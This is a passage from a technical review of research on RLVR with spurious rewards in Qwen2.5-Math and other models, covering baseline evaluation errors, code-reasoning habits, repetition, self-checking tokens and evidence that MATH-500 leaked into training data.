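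Training still raises the 1.5B model's score by 13.8 points over the same prompt. Training may matter more for this model because it has more unwanted behaviors to correct, or because it follows an example less reliably.

The official examples did much worse than the wind-pressure example. On AMC 2023, the four official examples together lowered the 7B model's score from 35.3% to 20.9%. The wind-pressure example may have done better because its solution is in the model's own style, so the model can imitate it without giving up its usual methods. But the comparison covers very few examples and doesn't separate the choice of problem from the style of the solution.

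A prompt can raise a model's score without being relevant to the question. In a follow-up post, the Spurious Rewards team put meaningless placeholder text around each test question. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as the 21.4 points from 300 steps of training with random rewards. The placeholder text also scored higher than two prompts from other studies, including the one that *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* uses. It can't have taught the model any mathematics, so the default prompt must have been a poor test of what the model could already do.

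Shao and colleagues report that gains from spurious rewards hold across several prompts, even though the starting score depends heavily on the prompt. The gains are therefore less likely to come from one unlucky choice of wording. Training could still mainly be making the model less sensitive to wording, since a model that learned to handle every prompt well would also improve under every prompt.

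In March 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues reported in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that changing the chat template could greatly change the scores of Qwen2.5-Math models. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, base models did significantly better with no template. This supports Wu, Zhang and colleagues' warning that an unfamiliar template can make a base model's starting score too low.

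Leaving out the template for every model wouldn't make comparisons fair. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that instruction-tuned models did best with a mathematical prompt inside their own template and lost accuracy without one. Because the best prompt differs between models, the choice of prompt can affect comparisons between model families. Shao and colleagues, for example, used the official system prompt for Qwen2.5-Math and no system prompt for the other models.

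### Were the starting scores too low?

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards* and the one-problem paper, with official or standardised scores for the same models. In most of the papers, the published starting scores were far too low, and in several cases the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when tested properly. They argue that better prompts, answer extraction and sampling settings could produce the same gains without training.

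The standardised scores come from Hochlehnert and colleagues, who tested many models on the same software, with suitable prompts and sampling settings tuned for each model. The table compares their MATH-500 scores with those from the one-problem experiments. The one-problem scores for Qwen2.5-7B come from Wu, Wang and colleagues' *Mirage or Method?*, and the others from Wang and colleagues.

| Model | Untrained, original study | Untrained, Hochlehnert and colleagues | After one-shot RLVR |
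|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 51.7 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 | 64.3 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.8 | 64.6 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 71.0 | 84.9 | 78.0 |

With the higher starting scores, the gain falls from 37 to 21 points for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math model and from 28 to 15 for the larger one. For Qwen2.5-7B it almost disappears. The trained DeepSeek model scores lower than the untrained one, probably because Wang and colleagues cut off its responses at 8,192 tokens, while Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed 32,768. Part of the DeepSeek model's 7-point gain may therefore come from shorter answers.

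The gains from spurious rewards also shrink when measured from a starting score of 64.3% instead of the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues reported for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 to 6.5 points, and the gain from incorrect labels falls from 24.1 to 9.2. The format-reward run ended at 63.2%, slightly below the higher starting score.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the post pointed out that these subtractions mix two test set-ups. A better set-up might add 15 points to every model, trained or not, and leave the gains unchanged. Checking this would require testing both versions of a model in the same way. Chandak and his co-authors agreed that this would be ideal but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. They added that two other papers also put the untrained 7B model near 64%, at 63.6% and 64.8%. They wrote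 that their main point was narrower, that it is unclear whether reinforcement learning improves reasoning if different sampling settings can also raise accuracy.

Other scores suggest that the better set-up does not add the same amount to every model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct scored 73.4% in Wang and colleagues' tests and 74.7% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, a rise of 1.3 points, while the base version rose by almost 16. A model that already finishes its answers has little to gain from a better set-up. If one-shot RLVR produces such a model, its score should barely change either, and the smaller gains in the table are more accurate. The random-reward model is harder to judge, because it may still have left some answers unfinished, and a better set-up could then raise its score. The Spurious Rewards team's follow-up post links to models, so it should be possible to test this directly.

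Wang and colleagues' low starting score of 36.0% on MATH-500 is reproducible, but it describes the model under one particular set-up. *#2 Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with REINFORCE++*, an online training log, reports 35.0% for the untrained model, using code based on Qwen's own evaluation software, and 61.2% after only 16 training steps.

Greedy decoding may be part of that set-up's problem. Wang and colleagues used it on MATH-500, and it can keep a model in a loop that random sampling would break. Hochlehnert and colleagues' figure for the 1.5B model is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points across three runs.

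Ordinary RLVR still produces gains when the same team tests the model before and after training. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured gains of 12 to 15 points on MATH-500 for three trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 22 points for one trained version of the 1.5B model. These gains are large and statistically significant, but the 7B gains are about half as large as those Shao and colleagues reported for correct rewards. In most cases, Alibaba's instruction-tuned versions scored at least as high on MATH-500 as the RLVR-trained ones.

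The re-evaluation was much less favourable for models that start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The OpenRS project had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR was the only trained version that improved robustly across benchmarks.

The position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that RLVR can turn abstentions into confident answers. If a benchmark has no penalty for wrong answers, a model that guesses where it used to abstain can only gain points, even if it has become less trustworthy.

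### Noise from small tests

Some reported gains are small enough to be due to chance. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed that controls sampling. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023. Changing the temperature changed scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computing clusters changed them by up to 8 points on AIME 2024.

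The noise was much smaller on MATH-500, where most models' scores had a standard deviation below 2 points across repeated runs. But on AIME 2025, Wang and colleagues' 2.5-point gain from one-shot RLVR amounts to less than one more problem solved. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

Testing one trained model repeatedly does not measure the variation between training runs. If the standard deviation between training seeds is 3 points, a value within the range that Chen, Jiao and colleagues found on MATH-500, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of $3\sqrt{2} \approx 4.2$ points. A gap of 7.4 points is then suggestive but not decisive. With five runs per condition, the standard error falls to 1.9 points, and the same gap would be hard to explain by seed variation alone.

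### Controls for an RLVR experiment

- **A tuned prompt for the untrained model.** Researchers should choose its prompt, worked example, temperature and token limit on separate problems, with as much care as they give to training. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the wind-pressure example sets the standard at 75.4%. The trained model should get the same treatment, since it may improve too.
- **A format-only reward.** This run needs the same problems, number of steps and other loss terms as the main run. On the full pool, leaving out the entropy term lowered the format reward's MATH-500 score from 65.0% to 61.4%, so a careless control could make the outcome reward look better than it is.
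- **Several seeds for training and for testing.** The report should give the spread as well as the mean. Extra test runs are cheap, but they can't replace extra training runs.
- **A fixed rule for choosing the checkpoint.** Researchers can use the last checkpoint, or the best one on problems that play no part in the final test. Suppose a run saves 100 checkpoints of equal quality, and their scores contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best score will then be about 2.5 points too high on average. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the real bias is smaller.

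## Which habits of reasoning does the training make more frequent?

After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B finishes and boxes more of its answers, and it also works through problems differently. Shao and colleagues most closely studied code reasoning, in which the model writes a program as part of its solution and then writes the output itself, without running the program.

### What code reasoning looks like

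One MATH-500 problem asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3) in simplest radical form. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote down the distance formula, put in the coordinates and then wrote a short Python program, which ended:

```
distance = math.sqrt(dx**2 + dy**2)
print(distance)
```

The model had no interpreter, so it made up the output, 10.816653826391969, which is correct to 14 decimal places. It then simplified $\sqrt{117}$ to $3\sqrt{13}$ by ordinary algebra and gave that as its answer.

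The program contributed little to this answer. In two other responses that Shao and colleagues print, the model had the right answer before it wrote any code. In another, the model relied on the program to convert 999 to base six and wrote 4323 instead of the correct 4343.

Whether the model uses code depends on the wording of the question. It still wrote code when the team changed the number in the base-six problem. When they reworded three versions of the problem to ask about counting objects with the digits 0 to 5, it answered all three without code. This time it converted 999 correctly, but it got 100 wrong. These results led the team to suspect, from only three examples, that the model had seen many similar questions with code solutions in pre-training. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, suggests in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that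 Alibaba may have produced such training data using a real code tool.

### A good habit in some models and a bad one in others

Shao and colleagues counted a response as code reasoning if it contained the string "python". The table shows, in percent, how often four untrained models used code reasoning on MATH-500 and how often they were right with and without it.

| Model | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
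|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 60.9 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 |

Qwen2.5-1.5B, OLMo2-7B and the two instruction-tuned Llama models never wrote code.

The 35.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is probably a mistake. Together with the other two figures in its row, it implies an overall score of 51.8%, but the model scored 49.4%. Elsewhere the paper gives 28.0%, which fits the 49.4%.

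The evidence that code is a bad habit in the last two models rests on few responses without code. Qwen2.5-7B answered 39 of the 500 problems without it, and OLMo2-7B-SFT answered 10, of which it got 4 right. The comparison also doesn't show that code causes the difference in accuracy in any of the models, because a model may write code more often on easier problems.

### What each reward does to the rate

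The majority-vote, format and incorrect-label rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rate of code reasoning from 65% to about 90% within 15 steps. Random rewards raised it more slowly, to as much as 95.6%, but did not raise it in the runs without clipping. Ground-truth rewards also raised it sharply at first, but it fell again as the model's answers in words became more accurate.

To find out where the gains came from, Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 test problems into four groups, according to whether the model used code before training and whether it did so after 150 steps. Each group's partial contribution score is its share of the total improvement:

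$$C_d = \frac{\text{correct answers in group } d \text{ after training} - \text{correct answers in group } d \text{ before}}{\text{correct answers on all problems after training} - \text{correct answers on all problems before}}.$$

On average over the five rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from problems on which the model switched from words to code, but this share varied widely between rewards. The next table shows the numbers of additional correct answers, calculated from the paper's accuracies and group sizes.

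| Reward | Code rate after 150 steps (%) | Words to code | Words both times | Code both times | Code to words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 47.4 | +36 | +62 | +14 | +32 | +144 |
| Majority vote | 72.4 | +68 | +29 | +24 | +14 | +135 |
| Incorrect label | 86.0 | +71 | +18 | +28 | +4 | +121 |
| Format | 93.2 | +83 | +8 | +21 | −2 | +110 |
| Random | 82.0 | +64 | +16 | −9 | +7 | +78 |

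With random rewards, the switch from words to code accounts for 64 of the 78 additional correct answers (82%). With ground-truth rewards, it accounts for 25%, and the largest part of the gain comes from problems that the model attempted in words both before and after training. By that point, the model used code less often than it had before training. Correct rewards therefore seem to improve the model differently from random ones, and Shao and colleagues take the later fall in code use as a sign that the model is learning something real.

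In the random-reward run, accuracy rose by 45 points on the 142 problems where the model switched to code and by 48 points on the 33 where it kept answering in words. The second group is small, and the scores don't show why the model improved, but the gain suggests that its answers in words had some fault that training could also fix without code.

A change in the mix of styles is also too small to explain the whole gain. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had used code on every problem and its accuracy with code had stayed at 60.9%, its score would have risen by 11.5 points. The actual gains after 300 steps were 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Some of the improvement must have come from higher accuracy within a style, unless code is much more accurate on the problems where the model originally used words than on those where it already used code.

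Reasoning in code seems to hurt Qwen2.5-7B's performance, and training with ground-truth, majority-vote or incorrect-label rewards made it less frequent. Problems on which the model switched from code to words accounted for 93.9% of the average performance gain. In OLMo2-7B-SFT, only the ground-truth and majority-vote rewards reduced the use of code.

Wu and colleagues found something similar when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles for *Mirage or Method?*. Ground-truth rewards reduced its use of code, but format and random rewards had no clear effect. A random reward can't favour words over code, so a model whose most common habit is a bad one has little to gain from it. This fits Shao and colleagues' finding that the random reward was the only one of the five rewards that did not clearly improve Qwen2.5-7B.

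### Forcing the model to write code

If Qwen2.5-Math scores higher because it writes code more often, then directly increasing how often it writes code should also raise its scores. Shao and colleagues first did this without training, by starting every response with "Let's solve this using Python." The table shows the MATH-500 scores (%).

| Model | Change | Usual prompt | Forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|
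| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +24.2 | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +15.0 | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +10.0 | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| OLMo2-7B | −1.2 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | −2.8 | 21.4 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.4 | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | −21.6 | 36.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | −28.6 | 36.8 | 8.2 |

For the four models that already used code, scores changed in the direction predicted by their earlier accuracy with and without code. The two Qwen2.5-Math models were more accurate with code and gained, while the other two were less accurate with it and lost, though OLMo2-7B-SFT's loss of 2.8 points could be chance. Surprisingly, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 10 points even though it never wrote code unprompted. It started at 3.0%, so the training may only have had to get it to give an answer.

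The forced opening changes more than how often a model uses code. Qwen2.5-7B already used code in 92.2% of its responses and was right in 39.9% of those. If it had used code every time at that accuracy, its score would have fallen by 1.7 points, but it fell by 19.4. In the distance example above, Qwen2.5-Math-7B set up the formula before writing the program. Announcing a program in the first sentence may lead a model to skip setting up the formula.

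The 15-point gain from the Python sentence may not be entirely due to code, since meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by even more, 19.4 points. A control sentence of the same length that doesn't mention code would show how much of the gain is due to code.

Shao and colleagues then trained the models by rewarding any response that contained "python". Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in over 99% of its responses after 20 steps. Both Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they had from the forced opening, while the other models improved little. This is better evidence than the forced opening, because the model can keep its usual opening and use code where it normally would. But the reward also reinforces whatever tends to come with code, such as reaching an answer.

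### Forbidding code

In the opposite test, a response earned a reward only if it met the usual condition and did not contain "python". The team report about 60 steps of training with this rule.

- With the format reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer improved.
- With the incorrect-label reward, it improved as much as before on MATH-500, and less than before on AMC and AIME.
- With the ground-truth reward, it still improved.
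- OLMo2-7B-SFT, which the plain format and incorrect-label rewards had made worse, now gained 8.9 and 5.5 points from them.

The OLMo result and the format result are what one would expect if writing code lowers OLMo's accuracy and raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's. The incorrect-label result does not fit this explanation. Training with incorrect labels had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's code rate to 86%, and most of the gain had come from problems where the model switched to code. If code had caused the gain, forbidding code should have removed much of the gain. On MATH-500, at least, the model can improve just as much without code.

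Shao and colleagues suggest that the incorrect-label reward still encourages other useful behaviour, such as less repetition. The format reward doesn't do the same, for less obvious reasons. Without code, the model may earn the format reward by boxing a hasty answer, which would rarely earn the incorrect-label reward because it would have to match a particular wrong label.

### Less repetition

Qwen2.5-Math models tend to get stuck in loops, and Shao and colleagues noticed that responses with code often avoid this. They therefore tried giving a reward of 1 to every response unless some string appeared in it more than ten times. This reward improved both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AMC, but had little effect on the other models or made them worse.

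Qwen2.5-Math-7B may be more accurate with code partly because its responses with code are less likely to get stuck in repetition. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the model scored 51.0% before training, and about 20% of its responses ended in repetition. If none of those responses was correct, its accuracy on the rest was about 64%, close to the 60.9% that Shao and colleagues measured for its responses with code. Comparing responses that use code with responses in words that don't end in repetition would show how much of the advantage remains.

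This would also explain the result of the incorrect-label run without code, since a looping response rarely gives an answer that could match a label. It would also explain why accuracy improved as much on problems the model kept answering in words as on those where it switched to code. Repetition may account for more of the results than code reasoning does.

### More self-checking

Wang and colleagues found that as they trained a model on one problem, words associated with self-reflection became more common in its answers to test problems. This could mean that the model scores higher because it checks its work more. The best test of this idea so far is in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), where Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer Qwen model, on a large set of problems with ordinary correct rewards. Its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 rose from 10.0%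 to 19.3%. Its average use of "Wait" rose from 0.3 to 5.7 times per response, and its responses nearly always began with "Alright, I have this problem".

The team then gave these habits to the untrained model, without changing its parameters, and measured its accuracy.

| Change to the untrained model | Accuracy on AIME (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Begin with "Alright, I" | 11.6 |
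| Insert "Wait" when a new heading follows a formula | 4.5 |
| Insert "Wait" whenever it is among the five likeliest tokens | 6.3 |
| Begin with "Alright" and insert "Wait" | 0.3 |
| Copy the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differ | 18.4 |

Forcing the untrained model to begin its answer with "Alright" recovers 35% of the gain from training. This figure is uncertain because adding the next word that the trained model would write cuts it to 17%, and the untrained model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run. Still, the result shows that a forced opening can raise a score without mentioning a method, which is another reason to run a control for the Python sentence.

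Inserting "Wait" by rule makes the model perform worse. Under the rule based on the five most likely tokens, all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained model writes "Wait" about as often. Pausing helps only when there is something to check, and the rules insert the word whether or not there is.

Replacing about 4% of the untrained model's tokens with the trained model's choices recovers 90.5% of the gain from training. Zhang and colleagues examined 9,099 of these replacements, taken from successful responses to problems that the untrained model never solved. Three quarters were ordinary wording changes, and only 2.6% involved opening words, pauses such as "Wait" or the prefix "Re". Words that researchers usually count as signs of self-checking therefore make up a small part of what training changed, although a single "Wait" in the right place can redirect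 the rest of the response.

This result is also a reason for caution about counts of the string "python". A change in how often a word appears shows that responses have changed, but the useful change may be something else in the same responses.

### Where an amplified habit comes from

*Select and Improve* (2026) offers a reason why correct rewards make some ways of reasoning more common. Its experiments use small models that have already learned more than one way to solve artificial problems. When forward reasoning suited 50%, 75% or 90% of the training problems, the models ended up using it in about the same percentage of responses, with nearly perfect accuracy. They had learned to pick the method that suited each problem, so they used forward reasoning more often when it suited more of the problems. The paper suggests that backtracking may become more frequent in large models for the same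 reason.

This explanation requires a reward that distinguishes good methods from bad ones. It could explain why Qwen2.5-7B stopped using code under ground-truth rewards, but not why Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code more often under random rewards.

Correct rewards may also teach new habits as well as select among existing ones. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, treat reasoning as a search for a path through a graph. They prove that a model trained only on examples of the shortest path doesn't learn to backtrack efficiently, while a model rewarded only for reaching the goal does. The second model then needs exponentially less computation to find an answer. The proof concerns an idealised model, but it shows that RLVR can increase backtracking without reviving a habit from pre-training. A spurious reward doesn't indicate whether the model reached the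 goal, so the proof gives no reason to expect it to have the same effect.

### Does one habit support a general account?

Lambert uses the term "Elicitation Theory" for the idea that post-training brings out useful behaviour already present in a model, and he regards the random-reward results as strong support for it. Code reasoning is good evidence for a modest version of the theory. Qwen2.5-Math already reasoned in code before training, random rewards made it do so more often, and rewarding only this habit raised its score. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the same habit was a disadvantage, and training with informative rewards reduced it.

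The evidence that code is the main cause is weaker. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can gain as much on MATH-500 without using code, and even if it always used code, its score would be well below what training achieves. Shao and colleagues call code reasoning a case study and not a complete explanation, and they kept that description in the version presented at ICML.

Spurious rewards also sometimes work in models without this habit. Wu and colleagues found that such rewards improved a Llama model on two types of logic task, though the model almost never wrote code on those tasks before or after training. Mao and colleagues trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint with random rewards on prompts in which random tokens replaced the question. The only intelligible text left was the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a separate line. The model's accuracy on synthetic arithmetic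 rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. They saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Training on prompts whose questions are missing can't teach the model to solve those questions, so it presumably strengthens some general way of responding to the instruction. That is elicitation in other model families, but nobody can yet say which habit is involved. An account that allows any unnamed habit could explain almost any gain. To test it, researchers would have to identify a habit before training, measure whether it helps that model, and predict from this whether a random reward will raise or lower the score. The results closest to such a test come from the four models that used code from the start, three of which are from the Qwen family. Zhang and colleagues' tests of openings and pauses add only another Qwen model.

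Lambert also limits the theory to training runs small enough for academic groups to afford. He expects much larger runs to teach models new behaviour, as reinforcement learning did for programs that play Go and chess.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes instead that spurious rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers more often in place of general reasoning. The reworded base-six problems fit both ideas, because a model that has seen a question many times might recall either a style of solution or the answer itself.

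## Had the models already seen the test problems?

The MATH-500 problems and their worked solutions were public years before Alibaba trained Qwen2.5. If they were in the training data, the model might score well by remembering them. "Contamination" can refer to three separate claims: the test problems were in the training data, the model answers them by recalling a solution instead of working one out, and spurious rewards raise the score by increasing this recall. Each claim can be true without the next. A model may remember nothing of a problem it was trained on, or it may recall solutions no better after training with spurious rewards than before.

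### Completing a problem from its opening words

Wu, Zhang and colleagues argued for all three claims in July 2025. They considered two explanations for Qwen2.5's gains from training with spurious rewards. The model may have memorised the test problems, or its mathematical ability may be so strong that even noisy training brings it out.

To test for memorisation, they cut each problem off after 40%, 60% or 80% of its text and had the model continue it, using greedy decoding and no chat template. They then counted how often the continuation matched the missing text exactly. Given "For how many positive integers $n > 1$ is", Qwen2.5-7B continued with "$2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power?", which matches MATH-500 word for word, and then worked out the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

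The table shows the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two benchmarks appeared after all three models. Models can sometimes guess the end of a problem they haven't seen. Given the first 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes 16.7% of AIME 2025, which it can't have seen, and Llama completes 17.8% of MATH-500. Correct guesses are rare when the models get 60%, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completes 39.2% of MATH-500 from the first 40%. Predictable endings therefore can't explain the results for the older benchmarks, and the evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's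 training data is very strong.

A low completion rate is weaker evidence that a model hasn't seen the problems than a high rate is that it has. Given the first 60% of each problem, the newer Qwen3-8B-Base completes 32.0% of MATH-500, but Qwen3-8B, which was trained further from that base model, completes only 5.8%. Qwen3-8B has presumably learned from the same text and become less likely to continue it. The near-zero rate on Minerva Math, which is older than Qwen2.5, therefore doesn't prove that the model never saw those problems.

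Wu, Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the model's continuation contained the correct answer. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and Llama-3.1-8B 2.4%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Llama-3.1-8B answers only 1.6% of the complete problems correctly. The instruction-tuned Llama, a better comparison, scores 43.6% on complete problems and 15.0% on truncated ones, so it keeps about a third of its score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B drops from 72.2% to 53.6%, keeping about three quarters.

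These scores don't show whether the model remembers the answers. It may remember the rest of the question and then solve it, as Qwen2.5-7B appears to have done with $2^{24}$. Changing a number in each problem would help distinguish remembering the answer from solving the problem, because a memorised answer would then be wrong.

### Arithmetic that nobody had published

To test whether spurious rewards work without memorised problems, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated a new benchmark, RandomCalculation. Their program starts from integers between 0 and 100, along with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It then repeatedly joins two expressions by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. An expression with five such operations is a five-step problem, for example

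$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2 \approx 8586.000365.$$

The benchmark has 1,000 problems of each length from 1 to 20 steps. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 700 five-step and 700 ten-step problems, keeping the other 300 of each for validation.

A reward for exact answers would almost never be positive, because many answers have long decimals. The correct reward therefore gives partial credit. If the model answers $a$ and the true value is $b$, the reward is

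$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. In the example above, an answer of 8586 earns 0.9998, an answer of 8600 earns about 0.50, and an answer of half the true value earns 0.25.

Correct rewards produced steady improvement, and the trained model received higher rewards than the best of 16 responses from the untrained model. Random rewards and incorrect labels made training unstable, with little or no gain on five-step problems and less on ten-step ones. The team attributes the small gains to the model learning the answer format. Inverted rewards, which are highest for the worst answers, quickly ruined performance.

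The success of the correct rewards shows that this kind of training could improve the model's performance on these problems. If spurious rewards worked by bringing out general mathematical ability, they should have produced some of the same improvement. Wu, Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination rather than strong mathematical ability.

This conclusion depends on there being only two possible explanations. But a useful habit could raise scores on MATH-500 without improving long decimal arithmetic. Code reasoning, for instance, may help a model set up a word problem but not calculate ten digits.

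Besides using new problems, the experiment also changed the training data and the metric. The MATH-500 runs trained on DeepScaleR and were scored by the share of correct answers, while the arithmetic runs trained on arithmetic and were scored by a reward with partial credit. A closer comparison would train a model with random rewards on DeepScaleR and test it on newly written problems similar to MATH-500 in topic and difficulty.

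*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), a study of models that reward themselves, found the same pattern on another synthetic arithmetic set, whose problems apply one to three operations to integers of two to six digits. Random rewards didn't improve the model and often made it worse. However, the study used instruction-tuned models, which rarely gain from spurious rewards on ordinary benchmarks either.

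### How training could increase recall

A starting score of about 50% seems low if Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised so much of MATH-500. Wu, Zhang and colleagues explain the low score by the chat template. The untrained model scores 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without it. Shao and colleagues' runs with random rewards and incorrect labels ended at 70.8% and 73.5%, so training with spurious rewards gained about as much as removing the template.

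The template also reduces the share of truncated problems the model answers correctly, from 53.6% to 20.2%. This fits the idea that the template blocks recall and training restores it. But the template marks the text as a user's question, so the model may try to answer the fragment instead of completing it. The drop may therefore be weak evidence of how well the model recalls a complete problem.

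To explain how random rewards help, the team combine memorisation with Shao and colleagues' clipping explanation, in which training favours tokens that are already very likely. If the tokens of memorised answers have high probabilities, training would make them even more likely. In ten-step arithmetic, the number tokens typically have probabilities near 0.5. The team argue that random updates mostly keep such tokens within the clipping limits, so clipping doesn't consistently raise or lower their probabilities.

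The team tested this on 100 problems each from MATH-500 and ten-step RandomCalculation. The number tokens in the trained model's MATH-500 answers had high probabilities both before and after random-reward training, while the probabilities in the arithmetic answers were more spread out. But a model can give a number a high probability without having memorized it. After writing $-1 + 5 =$, a model is very likely to write 4 even if the problem is new, whereas long decimals are less predictable at every step.

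Wu, Zhang and colleagues also compared responses before and after training, using a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. With random rewards, the similarity was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on the arithmetic problems. They see the higher similarity on MATH-500 as a sign of recall. It could also mean that solutions to school problems follow a standard form, or that training mostly helped the model finish solutions it was already writing.

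### Looking for recall inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, first released in January 2026, Yan, Li and colleagues looked for recall in the model's internal processing. They compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained with spurious rewards, and labelled a problem as leaked if only the trained version got it right and as stable if both did.

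They first measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. During training with incorrect labels, Qwen's perplexity fell on the correct answers to MATH-500 but rose on the full text of problem and answer. For Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, perplexity rose on both. The Qwen result suggests that the correct answers became easier for the model to produce, although training had not rewarded them. It doesn't show whether the model recalled them or had become better at solving the problems.

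Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 28 layers, each with an attention part, which combines information from different positions, and a feed-forward part, which many researchers regard as the main store of factual knowledge. Yan and colleagues copied activations from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this restored. Copying from the feed-forward parts restored more of it than copying from the attention parts. Recovery stayed high up to layer 20 and fell sharply at layer 21.

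They concluded from this and other measurements that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of a stored answer and that layers 21 and 22 adapt the model's internal representation to it. A simple classifier was also best at telling leaked problems from stable ones when it used the activations at layer 20.

The copying experiment alone doesn't single out layers 18 to 20, because recovery was high in earlier layers too. The classifier may have detected how difficult a problem was rather than whether the model had memorized it, since the stable problems are those the model solved from the start.

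In more direct tests, the team restored the original feed-forward weights in some layers of the trained model and measured its accuracy on the leaked problems.

| Feed-forward weights | MATH-500, leaked problems (%) | Minerva Math, leaked problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in all layers | 98 | 88 |
| Original in layers 21–22 | 92 | 78 |
| Original in layers 18–20 | 86 | 72 |
| Original in all layers except 21–22 | 80 | 32 |
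| Untrained model | 78 | 50 |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on the leaked MATH-500 problems. Accuracy on the stable problems hardly changed. On Minerva Math, keeping the trained weights only in layers 18 to 20 gave 42%, below the untrained model's score. These layers can't produce the gain alone, and Yan and colleagues conclude that the two groups of layers work together.

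They also scaled the activity of selected neurons up or down. At layer 18, suppressing them lowered accuracy by 3.8 points and amplifying them raised it by 4.4. Scaling had no consistent effect on benchmarks without leaked problems. However, the team had selected the neurons partly by whether they promoted the tokens of the correct answer, so amplifying them could help a model give that answer even if it had never memorised it.

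One response does look like recall. The problem is to sum an infinite series built from Fibonacci numbers, and the correct answer is 2. With the selected neurons amplified, the model listed partial sums that rose to 2.519, wrote that they were approaching 2, and answered 2. The answer contradicts the model's calculation, so it may well have come from memory, though a lucky guess is possible.

The team's main example of a leaked problem is less convincing. The model has to turn $-4 < 2(x-1) < 8$ into the form $a < x < b$ and give $a + b$, which is 4. In the successful response, it derives $-1 < x < 5$ step by step and adds the two ends. In the failed response, it writes a program that doesn't add 1 to the upper limit, and gets 3. Yan and colleagues found that late layers still promoted the token 4 in the failed response, and took this as a sign that the model had stored the answer. But 4 is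 also the incorrect upper limit in that program, so the model could have taken it from its own text.

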